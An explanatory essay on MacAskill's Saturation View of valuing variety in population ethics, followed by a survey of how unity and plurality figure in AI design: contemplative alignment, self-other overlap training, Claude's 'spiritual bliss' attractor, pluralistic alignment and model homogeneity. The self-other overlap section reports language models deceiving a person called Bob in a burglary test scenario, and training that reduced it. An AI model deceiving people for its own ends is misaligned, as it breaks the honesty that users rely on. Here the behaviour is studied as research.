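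Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He recognizes that the usual reason for diminishing returns doesn't apply. We enjoy the eleventh orange less because we remember the first ten, but each Alice experiences her life as if for the first time. He also suggests that it may be unjust to give Alice so many lives when other people could have had one each. But any injustice would be the same if those people were exactly like Alice, so this is a reason to spread lives among more people, not to make those people different.

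### Four reasons to value variety

MacAskill accepts that people might prefer Variety for other reasons. Variety helps us learn, and since we aren't sure what is valuable, it is prudent not to rely on only one kind of life. He thinks the preference remains even after we account for these reasons, and gives four arguments.

MacAskill begins with a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has yet felt. Some other moment is very slightly better and takes no more resources to produce, so a civilisation that maximised welfare would repeat that one endlessly and the first would never happen. MacAskill considers this a tremendous loss. In the discussion of *The Saturation View* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader gave a reverse example. If we had to choose between repeating a terrible torture for ever and alternating it with a slightly worse one, the reader wouldn't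 want to alternate them for the sake of variety. This is a fair test of whether we value variety as such, but people who value variety only among good things, in line with Chisholm's principle, can agree with the reader about torture.

MacAskill also thinks that most of us would rather have a very long life full of different wonderful experiences than relive the best experience again and again, even if we could never get bored. Some utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one we would choose if we had to live through everybody's life in turn. If they are right, a preference for variety within one life also applies to the world as a whole.

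The third argument starts from achievements and works of art. The first person to reach the South Pole did something more valuable than the thousandth, and Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than its replicas. Perhaps experiences also have special value when they happen for the first time. The forum reader imagines a polar bear that takes a route no bear has ever taken, with no effect on anyone's welfare, and doesn't care about it. This suggests being first matters only when the thing is worth doing or someone can appreciate its novelty.

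Finally, MacAskill argues that valuing variety helps with several old problems in population ethics. The same reader points out that this is a reason to accept his particular theory, and that other ways of valuing variety might not have the same benefits.

Several critics think that variety already counts as part of welfare. If everyone in Homogeneity is as well off as the best-off person in Variety, their welfare levels must already include anything they lose by living among copies. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter adds that Homogeneity is a mass deception, because everyone in it remembers friends and lovers who don't exist. The only inhabitants are copies of one person. If real relationships are part of a good life, as many theories of welfare hold, these people are badly off, and a theory based on welfare needn't favour their world.

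The critics' argument seems right about Homogeneity as MacAskill describes it, but it only raises the size of what we would have to copy. A civilisation could copy a whole community whose members differ from one another and have real friendships. Kent anticipated this by letting "Alice" stand for as large a group as a good life requires, and Livermore's copied colonies work the same way. A reader of MacAskill's replies accepts that many copies of an improved Earth wouldn't be obviously worse than a more varied world. The case for variety is weaker here, because each person already has plenty of it.

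The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, which cites Humboldt and Mill, raises a different objection. It argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth caring about by living in different ways. A philosopher can't rank futures in advance, since the knowledge people will gain in them doesn't exist yet. This is a good reason to be modest about any formula. But the essay also says that some futures are much better than others, so it doesn't reject comparison entirely. As with Yudkowsky's repeated moment, the usefulness of discovery can't explain why people would still want variety once nothing was left to discover.

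### Lighting a map of experiences

MacAskill asks us to picture all possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. A lamp hangs over each point. Each good experience sends current to the lamp above its kind and to the lamps nearby, and better experiences send more. A lamp gets brighter as its current rises, but by less and less, approaching a maximum brightness that it never reaches. The more brightly a world lights the wheel, the better it is. Bad experiences light a second set of lamps in the same way, and we subtract their light from the total.

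In symbols, the value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s),

where the positive intensity at a point *s* is

I⁺(s) = Σ f(uᵢ) κ(d(tᵢ, s) / R(uᵢ)),

added up over all the good experiences. I⁻ is the same sum for the bad ones, using the size of their negative welfare. The other symbols mean:

- *tᵢ* is the type of experience *i*, meaning its qualitative character, and *uᵢ* is its welfare level. Welfare isn't part of the type.
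- *d* is the distance between two types. The less alike they are, the larger it is.
- *R* is the reach of an experience, the distance at which it stops contributing. It can be greater for better experiences.
- *κ* describes how the contribution fades, from 1 at the experience's own type to 0 at the edge of its reach.
- *f* turns welfare into intensity. In the simplest version, it leaves the number unchanged.
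- *φ* is the saturation function, which turns intensity into illumination. It rises from 0 towards 1 and is concave, so each further unit of intensity adds less.
- *C* is how much value a point can contribute when fully lit.
- *μ* measures the size of a region of types, so that we can add up illumination over the whole map.

MacAskill illustrates this with a square grid of nine cells, using φ(x) = x/(x + 1). The eight outer cells represent types of strongly good or bad experience, and the centre cell represents experiences that are barely good or bad. An outer type divides its welfare equally among its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so a corner type contributes to four cells and an edge type to six. A centre type contributes only to its own cell.

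Suppose a world contains two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with welfare 6 and a turquoise one with welfare −4. Red is in a corner of the grid, purple is on the edge beside it, and turquoise is in another corner. Red has a total welfare of 8, so it contributes 8/4 = 2 to each of its four cells. Purple contributes 6/6 = 1 to each of its six, and turquoise contributes 4/4 = 1 unit of negative welfare to each of its four.

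| Cells | Intensity | Illumination of each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that both red and purple reach | 3 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Two that only purple reaches | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Four that turquoise reaches | 1 (negative) | 1/2 | −2 |
| Total | | | 2 |

No cell's illumination can reach 1, and one type lights at most six cells, so a world with only one type always scores less than 6, however much welfare it contains. A world with all eight outer types lights all nine cells, and with enough welfare its score can come as close to 9 as we like.

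| Total welfare | All in one edge type | Spread equally over the eight outer types |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 3.69 | 4.50 |
| 96 | 5.65 | 8.14 |
| 960 | 5.96 | 8.91 |

The monoculture with 960 units is worse than the varied world with 96. In the full theory, MacAskill wants each type to light only a tiny part of the map, so the grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells. He also wants *φ* to stay almost linear until there are very many similar experiences. An exact copy or near-copy of a happy life would then add nearly as much value as the original. In "Answer to Job", by contrast, an exact copy adds nothing, and a tiny change restores its full value. MacAskill's version is also an answer to a man who asked whether having an identical twin made him worth less than other people.

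The theory sets a high standard for the future. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill says a world of joyful and very diverse human lives might still achieve only a small fraction of what is possible, because it would leave out everything unlike us. He also thinks people who each chose the best life for themselves could end up living alike, and might do better to agree to live differently.

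### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit pointed out that adding up welfare leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Ten people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1,000, while 1,001 people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 1,001.

The Mere Addition Paradox reaches much the same conclusion without adding up welfare. It starts with ten people at a welfare level of 100. We raise them to 101 and add 10,000 people at 1, whose lives are worth living. This surely doesn't make things worse. We then make everyone equal at 1.2, which raises both the total and the average. This seems to be an improvement, but it leaves 10,010 people whose lives are barely worth living. If each step is acceptable, the last population is better than the first.

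The Saturation View accepts the addition but not necessarily the equalisation. On the grid, the varied world with 96 units of welfare scores 8.14. Barely good experiences brighten only the centre, which is already at 0.95, so adding any number of them raises the score by less than 0.05. A world of only barely good experiences lights only the centre and scores less than 1. MacAskill restricts the equality principle, like the other principles, to cases where the types of experience stay the same. They can't stay the same here, because the outer types don't exist in a barely good form.

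The result therefore depends on an assumption MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement, which is that barely good experiences cannot cover as much of the map as better ones can, however many there are and however we arrange them. If barely good experiences could cover every cell, enough of them would score more than 8.14, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return.

One of MacAskill's two defences of the assumption is that the map records only variety worth having, and that our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence about which variety that is. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum calls the assumption an ad hoc patch and says that barely good lives might be more diverse than excellent ones. If we draw the map to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the theory is consistent with our judgement but doesn't explain it.

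The other defence is that some experiences, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, can't be barely good, whereas few experiences exist only in a barely good form. This is plausible and doesn't depend on the result we want. MacAskill also argues that "barely good" covers only a tiny range of welfare levels and so probably little variety. This is less convincing, because he has said that an experience's welfare isn't part of its type.

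Barely good lives can differ greatly even if barely good experiences are alike. Someone could fall in love, write a great novel and suffer so much that her life was only just worth living. Suppose a huge population with such lives has joys of every kind but pains of only one kind. The joys would cover nearly the whole map of good experiences, and the pains only a small part of the map of bad ones, so on the Saturation View the world would be close to the best possible. MacAskill accepts a version of the Repugnant Conclusion with these "rollercoaster" lives. He doesn't find it repugnant, and is commissioning research on whether other people do.

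Earlier philosophers had tried to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by making the value of extra people depend on how many there already are. Thomas Hurka proposed such a view in 1983, in the paper that discusses Aquinas's angel and stone. In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng described a simple version that multiplies average welfare by a number that rises with the population but levels off. Suppose the multiplier for *n* billion people is 10*n*/(*n* + 10). Ten billion people with an average welfare of 100 then score 500, while a population with an average welfare of 1 scores less than 10, however large it is.

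But these variable-value views depend only on how many people there are and how well off they are, so a billion copies of one person are as good as a billion different people who are equally well off. They also imply that adding happy people can make the world worse. If we add ten billion people with welfare 1 to the ten billion with welfare 100, the average falls to 50.5 and the score falls to about 337. On the Saturation View, adding a good experience never lowers the value of the world.

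The ceiling on value also avoids what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that we should give up any guaranteed outcome, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently enormous. Adding up welfare leads to fanaticism when combined with the usual way of multiplying values by probabilities. If value has a ceiling, no outcome is good enough to make up for a very small chance of getting it. On the grid, no world is worth as much as 9, so a guaranteed world worth 4.5 is better than any gamble with less than a 1 in 2 chance of a better world and otherwise nothing.

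People often reach fanaticism by small steps. A 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare seems better than a guarantee of the original amount, and we can repeat the offer. After 50,000 rounds, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 5 sextillion. MacAskill can say to stop when another tenfold increase could only produce more of what already exists in abundance. But a reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that value can have diminishing returns and still have no upper limit, as with a logarithm. With such a function, both fanaticism and the Repugnant Conclusion could come back. So valuing variety isn't enough to avoid them, and MacAskill also has to assume that the total value on the map is finite.

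### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better than Variety. He says that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better. We could tell that person that the universe is now more varied, but "no one benefits from this variety".

MacAskill answers that his claim is about the pattern of the world, and that he never said variety was better for each person in it. Anyone who sees value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what they do for someone's welfare must also reject a strict form of Pareto, though Thornley may be willing to reject those values.

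Another reply to Thornley's objection applies when the choice is about whom to create. If a civilisation creates the judge instead of a third gardener, the judge can't complain that she should have had the gardener's life, because a copy of the gardener would have been someone else. The objection is much stronger when the same people exist either way. If we could make an existing judge happier by turning her into another contented gardener, and she wanted this, the Saturation View could still imply that we shouldn't. She would then be less happy than she could have been, for the sake of a pattern that perhaps nobody would ever notice.

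A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objects by appealing to the separateness of persons. When utilitarians add up welfare, they at least count each person's good in full. On the Saturation View, your happiness counts for less if others have already been happy in the same way, so the commenter thinks it matters only for what it adds to a collection, not for your sake. MacAskill could reply that your happiness is just as good *for you* and adds less only to the value of the world. The distinction is coherent, but it would be little comfort to someone who missed out on help because their happiness would add less.

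### What happens elsewhere

MacAskill makes the value of an experience depend on what else exists, so he gives up Separability. He thinks this is unavoidable, since an experience can add variety only in relation to other experiences. Separable theories have the advantage that we can decide whether to have children without first finding out how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

The Saturation View limits this problem more than Ng's theory does. If two populations light entirely different parts of the map, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. The Egyptians would matter to our choices only if their experiences were very like ours and there had been huge numbers of them. MacAskill adds that if trillions of exact copies of Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to create something new. That is plausible when we are deciding what to create, but less so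 when we are deciding whether to help an Egyptian farmer who is already alive.

We don't know how many similar beings exist elsewhere, and the number may be very large. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) found that many theories that violate Separability agree closely with theories that simply add up values when our choices don't affect most of the world's population. By their conservative estimate, which counts only mammals and gives mice much less weight than humans, this unaffected population is more than a thousand times larger than the present human population.

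On the Saturation View, if we can change the world only slightly, the change in value should be roughly proportional to the size of our effects, much as a lamp's brightness changes roughly in proportion to a slight change in current. We could then add up our effects. Each type of experience would have its own weight, which would be low for types that were already common. The calculation would be simple, but we would have very little idea what weights to use.

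The commenter who raised the separateness of persons also argues that these weights could have strange results. Suppose nobody has ever eaten an M&M or anything like it, but a certain kind of blissful life has happened countless times. On this view, it might then be better to give one person an M&M than to give that bliss to a vast number of people whose lives are now not worth living. MacAskill expects such cases only where there are astronomical numbers of near-copies. Another critic replies that the Repugnant Conclusion also requires astronomical numbers, and MacAskill counts that conclusion against adding up welfare.

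An infinite universe is the extreme case. If it contains enough random variation, every kind of experience happens infinitely often, each kind already contributes as much value as it can, and nothing we do makes any difference. Bostrom had raised a similar difficulty for the view that identical experiences count as one. According to the Forethought draft, infinite worlds are a worse problem for the total view, which gives many of them no definite value. The Saturation View gives every infinite world a definite value, and if a world contains infinitely many copies of only one type of life, we can improve it by adding a few lives of other types.

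For worlds that are already fully saturated, MacAskill suggests using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. One more happy person would then make the world better by an infinitely small amount, which would at least put our options in the right order. This might also be enough in practice, because any real chance that the universe is finite would outweigh infinitely small differences, and we would act as though it were finite. But in an infinite universe of this kind, a massacre would still make the world worse by only an infinitely small amount.

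### Inequality and torture

A commenter called Vitalik worried that the view favours inequality. If a billion people have moderately good lives and we have something extra to give, it might be best to turn one person into a wealthy tycoon, since there are no tycoons yet. MacAskill replies that the tycoon would add variety only if her life were also different in character, because welfare isn't part of the type. If variety stays the same, an unequal distribution is never better than an equal one with the same total. But he accepts that an unequal world can still be better if it is varied enough.

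This is one reason he prefers to apply the theory to experiences rather than whole lives. If lives were the units, we would have a reason to help eccentrics before conventional people, even when the conventional people were worse off and we could help them more. Using experiences as the units reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a lifelong hermit probably has some experiences that hardly anyone else has.

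The Saturation View has more difficulty with bad experiences. MacAskill describes two hells with the same number of people. In one, each person suffers a different torture, and in the other, everyone suffers exactly as the worst-off person in the first does. If varied suffering covers more of the negative map, the varied hell may be worse even though its inhabitants suffer slightly less on average. MacAskill weakly agrees that it is worse, as do Baum and Owe, but Livermore and several forum readers disagree. MacAskill says people who disagree could treat all suffering as a single type.

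That would make the different tortures count alike, but it wouldn't help with what he considers the strongest argument against the view, the problem of cheap suffering. If suffering saturates, more of it hardly matters once there is enough. Suppose a world on the grid contains only turquoise suffering, with a total welfare of −4,000. The suffering lights its four cells to about 0.999 each. Doubling it makes the world worse by only about 0.002. Adding a single barely good experience, with welfare 0.005, makes the world better by about 0.005, so doing both would be better than doing neither. Treating all suffering as one type could make this happen sooner, because all kinds of suffering would then draw on the same limited amount of disvalue.

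MacAskill could avoid this by adding up suffering without limit while keeping the ceiling on good experiences. But then fanaticism returns in a negative form. A guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering would be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with a tiny chance of enough lives barely worse than nothing.

He argues that any theory that limits how bad the world can be has something like the problem of cheap suffering. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or full of suffering. You can do something that will create one barely good life if it is empty, but make a trillion more people suffer if it is full. If the suffering is already close to the limit, the trillion extra people make almost no difference to the expected value, so on such a theory you should go ahead. We must therefore accept fanaticism, accept cheap suffering, or stop multiplying values by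 probabilities. MacAskill would set the limit so high that cheap suffering could arise only in astronomically terrible worlds. This makes the problem rarer, but the trillionth extra person in such a world would still suffer as much as the first.

### One life or many moments

In his replies, MacAskill connects variety with the idea that we are all one. Utilitarians usually deny that the boundaries between people are morally fundamental. He says this can lead in two directions, using a distinction from the British philosopher John Broome. On a "disuniting" approach, the value of each moment of experience is independent of every other moment, even those of the same person, so it is natural to add the values up. On a "uniting" approach, all beings are like parts of one person, so what happens to other people can affect the value of what happens to me, just as my own past can. MacAskill wouldn't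 want to spend his life repeating one blissful moment, and on the uniting approach he shouldn't want this for the universe either.

He also uses this to answer Thornley. If I choose a varied life, some of my days will be less good than they could have been, but it would be odd for me to complain on behalf of one of those days. If everyone is part of one life, it would be just as odd for the judge to complain.

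MacAskill says he doesn't want to rely heavily on the metaphysics, and he is right to be cautious. If boundaries between people don't matter, we should treat a life and a world alike, but we could do this either by valuing variety in both or by giving up our preference for variety within a life. Parfit's arguments may even support the second option. He thought that a life is less unified than we suppose, and if he is right, we have less reason to judge it as a whole. Open individualists, who think there is only one subject, can also take either option.

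Our preference for a varied life may depend on memory, too. Suppose you will spend a year on holiday but forget each day overnight. You could go to the lake every day, which you like best, or spend half your days in the mountains, which you like slightly less. If you could remember your days, you would probably want to spend some in the mountains, but many people who forgot them would be tempted to choose the lake every time. Separate people are more like the forgetful holidaymaker, because none of them remembers anyone else's day.

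We also want patterns other than variety in a life. Most of us would like our lives to get better, and many would rather spend forty years with one person than one year each with forty people. If the world is like one life, we should presumably want it to improve over time, and perhaps want people to be alike in some respects.

The Forethought draft also makes a more modest suggestion, based on Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity with someone in the future. If this continuity doesn't need a particular kind of cause, then a person exactly like me in a distant galaxy has what matters in my survival. MacAskill speculates that the region of the map my life can light might consist of the lives related to mine in this way. Near-copies would then add less because they are, to some extent, more of the same life. Unlike the idea that we are all one, this explains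 why only similar lives reduce how much each other adds. But it treats the boundary between me and my copy as shallow and the boundary between me and a stranger as deep, so MacAskill can't easily combine the two ideas.

Neither idea gives him a reason to merge minds or to keep them apart. If the theory applies to experiences, an afternoon at the lake adds the same kind of experience whether it belongs to one of a billion people or to a single enormous mind. The exceptions are experiences that only a separate mind can have, such as waiting for a letter without knowing what it says, or enjoying someone else's oboe playing. If everyone merged, those kinds of experience would no longer occur, which would be a loss on the Saturation View.

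## Unity and plurality as aims in the design of AI systems, since 2024

MacAskill's worry about endless near-copies concerns digital minds that may never exist. People who work on today's AI systems have begun to use both unity and plurality as design aims. Some want a system to distinguish less between itself and others, so that it will be less selfish or deceptive. Others want systems to express many points of view because people disagree. Nearly all of them want unity or plurality as a means to something else.

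### Non-duality as a safeguard

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, propose building four principles, drawn mainly from Buddhism, into AI systems:

- *Mindfulness*: the system keeps watch over its own goals and reasoning.
- *Emptiness*: it treats its goals and beliefs as provisional.
- *Non-duality*: it doesn't treat the boundary between self and other as fundamental.
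- *Boundless care*: it tries to reduce the suffering of all beings.

They hope these principles will keep a system well behaved even when it becomes too capable for people to control. Like Shankara, they regard separateness as a kind of mistake, but they want to keep more of it than he did. A system must still distinguish its own actions from other people's, or it can't predict what its actions will do.

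They sketch non-duality in the mathematics of active inference, a theory on which brains and other systems perceive and act so as to reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they observe. The quantity to reduce is called free energy:

F = ∫ q(s, e) ln [ q(s, e) / ( p(o | s, e, γₑ) p(s | e) p(e) ) ] ds de.

Here *s* is the system's own states, *e* the states of its environment and *o* its observations. The function *q* is the system's current estimate of *s* and *e*, and *p* is its model of how all three are related. The parameter *γₑ* sets how confident the system is in the environment's contribution to its observations. The system therefore estimates its own states and those of its environment together, without assuming from the start that the two are separate.

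A joint estimate does not obviously make a system kind. A pickpocket tracks his own hand and his victim's attention together in order to steal. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that emptiness and non-duality may not produce benevolent motives by themselves, so they add boundless care. Their formula for care has a separate variable for other beings' well-being, and the system gives extra weight to signs of distress.

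They want non-duality because a system that equates other people's suffering with its own will be less likely to cause it. This may be less safe than it sounds, because people often accept their own suffering for a later benefit. If a system thought of Nadia's loss as its own, it might flood her farm as readily as a patient agrees to a painful operation. The safeguard works better if the system also remembers that Nadia is someone else and can refuse.

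Laukkonen and colleagues speculate that intrinsic value lies in conscious experiences that feel good or bad, and nothing in their proposal makes unity good in itself. They also think a system could act on non-duality without being conscious, in which case no minds would have united.

They ran a pilot experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 100 harmful prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. They compared the unmodified prompts with six contemplative versions. Four versions used one principle each, another asked the model to relax its prior assumptions, and the last combined the principles. A language model scored every answer on seven criteria. Most of the contemplative versions did better than the unmodified prompts by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.05). The combined version did consistently well, especially on prompts about self-harm, sexual exploitation and hate speech.

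The unmodified prompts contained no extra instruction, so we can't tell whether the contemplative ideas helped or whether any request to think carefully would have done as well. Asking the model to reflect on a doctor's duties would have been a useful comparison. The benchmark is also a weak test of non-duality, since a system can refuse to help someone plan self-harm regardless of how it represents the boundary between itself and that person.

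### Making self and other similar inside a model

One training method that Laukkonen and colleagues recommend for building non-duality into language models already existed. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, based it on the theory that we empathise with people partly because our brains represent them in some of the same ways as they represent us. The method works as follows:

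1. Give the model a sentence about itself, in which it plans to steal something and has to suggest a room to itself.
2. Give it the same sentence about a man called Bob.
3. Record the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, at one chosen layer of the network. Take the average squared difference between the two sets.
4. Adjust the model slightly to make this difference smaller, and repeat.

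If there were only two activations, 2 and 5 for the model and 4 and 4 for Bob, the average squared difference would be (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Training pushes this number towards zero but doesn't directly reward honest answers.

Carauleanu and colleagues then tested three models on a story about a burglary. The model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, but only the model knows which of two rooms it is in. The other holds a cheap object. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model deceives him if it sends him to the wrong room.

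| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The last column averages five training runs, each tested on 250 examples. On a general test of ability, Mistral's score hardly changed, and the larger models' scores, which had been just under 9, fell by about half a point or less. In a new story about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time. Agents trained this way also became less deceptive in a simple simulated game.

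These effects are large, though the models are much weaker than the leading ones of 2026. It is also unclear what the models learnt. In the burglary story, the honest answer is always the room with the expensive object, which is also the room a thief would choose. A model could do well by naming the more attractive room, without having become more honest in general. A story in which the honest answer was the less attractive room would help to show which of these had happened.

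Carauleanu and colleagues used overlap as a means to honesty and checked that there wasn't too much of it. In another story, the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model must say where Bob thinks it is. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time. Losing the distinction between Bob and themselves would have counted as a failure. Schopenhauer similarly argued against Cassina that compassionate people know throughout that the sufferer is someone else.

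### When Claude talks to Claude

In May 2025 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and its tests, that two copies of the model talking to each other tended to discuss consciousness and then thank each other more and more effusively. According to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, by 30 turns most of the conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness. Many included Sanskrit, emoji or silence in the form of empty space. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state towards which the conversations tended, and said that it had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

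Not every conversation drifted. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's description of others that began the same way but typically ended naturally before any bliss. A forum post called *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives the frequency as about 100% of open-ended conversations, which is more than these passages support.

Jake Eaton, who interviewed Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the pattern as a kind of feedback loop. That is plausible because each copy replies to what the other just wrote, and both have the same tendencies. If each reply were only 10% more rapturous than the one before, the conversation would be about 17 times as rapturous after 30 replies. Some of Anthropic's test conversations also ran for a fixed number of turns, so the models had to keep talking after they finished their task.

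Two copies of Claude ending up discussing unity isn't evidence that unity is good, because a topic can recur in their conversations without being valuable. Claude has also learnt from a huge amount of human writing, including the writing of mystics, so its agreement with them isn't independent evidence for what they believed. The agreement between the copies adds almost nothing, since they are about as alike as two speakers can be.

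Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) takes the sceptical view that such software has no goals or desires. But even if Claude were conscious and sincerely believed that all minds are one, the conversations would be weak evidence that unity is good, because that belief is about what minds are. As with open individualism, we would still need a reason to think that separate streams of experience would be better if they joined.

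### Three ways to represent disagreement

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If they combine everyone's ratings into a single standard, the model may learn to give the majority's answer nearly every time. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to avoid this. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. Suppose 90% of a town's residents want to close its centre to cars, 10% don't, and we ask a model what the town should do.

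- *Overton pluralism*: the model gives every reasonable answer, which here means the case for closing the centre and the case against. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model faithfully takes the perspective we ask for, such as that of a shopkeeper who depends on deliveries.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population. If we ask it 100 times, it favours closing the centre about 90 times.

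These forms can produce different amounts of variety. If the two opinions are a distance of 1 apart, Stirling's formula gives the distributional model's answers a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An Overton answer that gave both sides equal space would score 0.25. If the whole town came to agree, the distributional model's score would fall to 0, though the model would still be working as intended.

Later work has tried to make these ideas practical. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which several models represent different communities and another merges their answers. The paper's own method instead trains one small model to give the range of views by itself. For distributional pluralism, researchers commonly compare a model's answers with opinion surveys, according to *Reflections and New Directions for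 Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

It can be hard to tell whether a model has taken on someone's perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examines models that make decisions for organisations with different policies. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their reasoning followed the organisation's values. We also have to decide whose opinions to represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the judgments of a whole population, a country or region, and a smaller group. In our town, a model that matched the overall 90% could still misrepresent a street where most people oppose the plan.

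Supporters of pluralistic alignment mostly want to treat existing disagreements fairly. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that a model's single answer may be arbitrary or biased. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that human values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. This is close to Berlin's view that genuine goods conflict. Neither argument implies that the world would be worse if people freely came to agree.

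Pluralistic alignment also gives no reason to have many AI systems, because a single model could provide all three forms. Such a model would resemble the merged mind that hears the quartet, works on the proof and feels the cold water, except that it may not experience anything.

### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, argues that language models from different developers have become too much alike. The concern is that many separate systems produce the same things, as in a monoculture, not that they have merged into one. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time, and Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

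The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. This measure is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. When a single model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results, partly with data from 43 of the original models. They found that 90.2% of the answers compared time to a river and 3.3% used weaving. In a fresh test of 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used the river. The answers therefore showed one very common comparison and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. Some answers in the fresh test offered several metaphors, but those that gave only one were slightly less varied than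 two equal clusters would be. However, time was one of the least diverse of the twelve topics they tried.

A more serious problem is that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, whose typical similarity is only about 0.11. Any two metaphors about time share a subject, a language and a format, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72.

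| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the original study | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, as labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, as grouped by a clustering method | 61% | 32% |

The figures in the first row come from min-p, a sampling method intended to make answers more varied. Pairs in the original study still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The models therefore do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested.

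Neither team has shown that models are less varied than people. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

If someone collected genuine human answers and found that only 40% used the river, we would know that models were less varied than people on this task. We could also measure whether people who used the models grew more alike. If that similarity made poetry duller or left fewer ideas to build on, something useful would be lost. But further measurements of similarity wouldn't settle the disagreement between Thornley and MacAskill, who could both accept the results. If readers enjoyed the poems just as much, Thornley could ask who was worse off, while MacAskill could say that the world had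 still lost something.

These studies also measure text rather than experience. If language models have no experiences, the repetition of river metaphors in their output would matter, on Livermore's view, only if it made the experiences of readers and writers more alike.

Jiang and colleagues found that min-p didn't solve the problem, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts can help. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of answers rose from 13.8 to 44.8. With their most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which accounts for how common each idea is, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and this could have been due to chance. They didn't establish whether the new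 metaphors were any good, which matters to people who value variety only among good things, as in Chisholm's principle.
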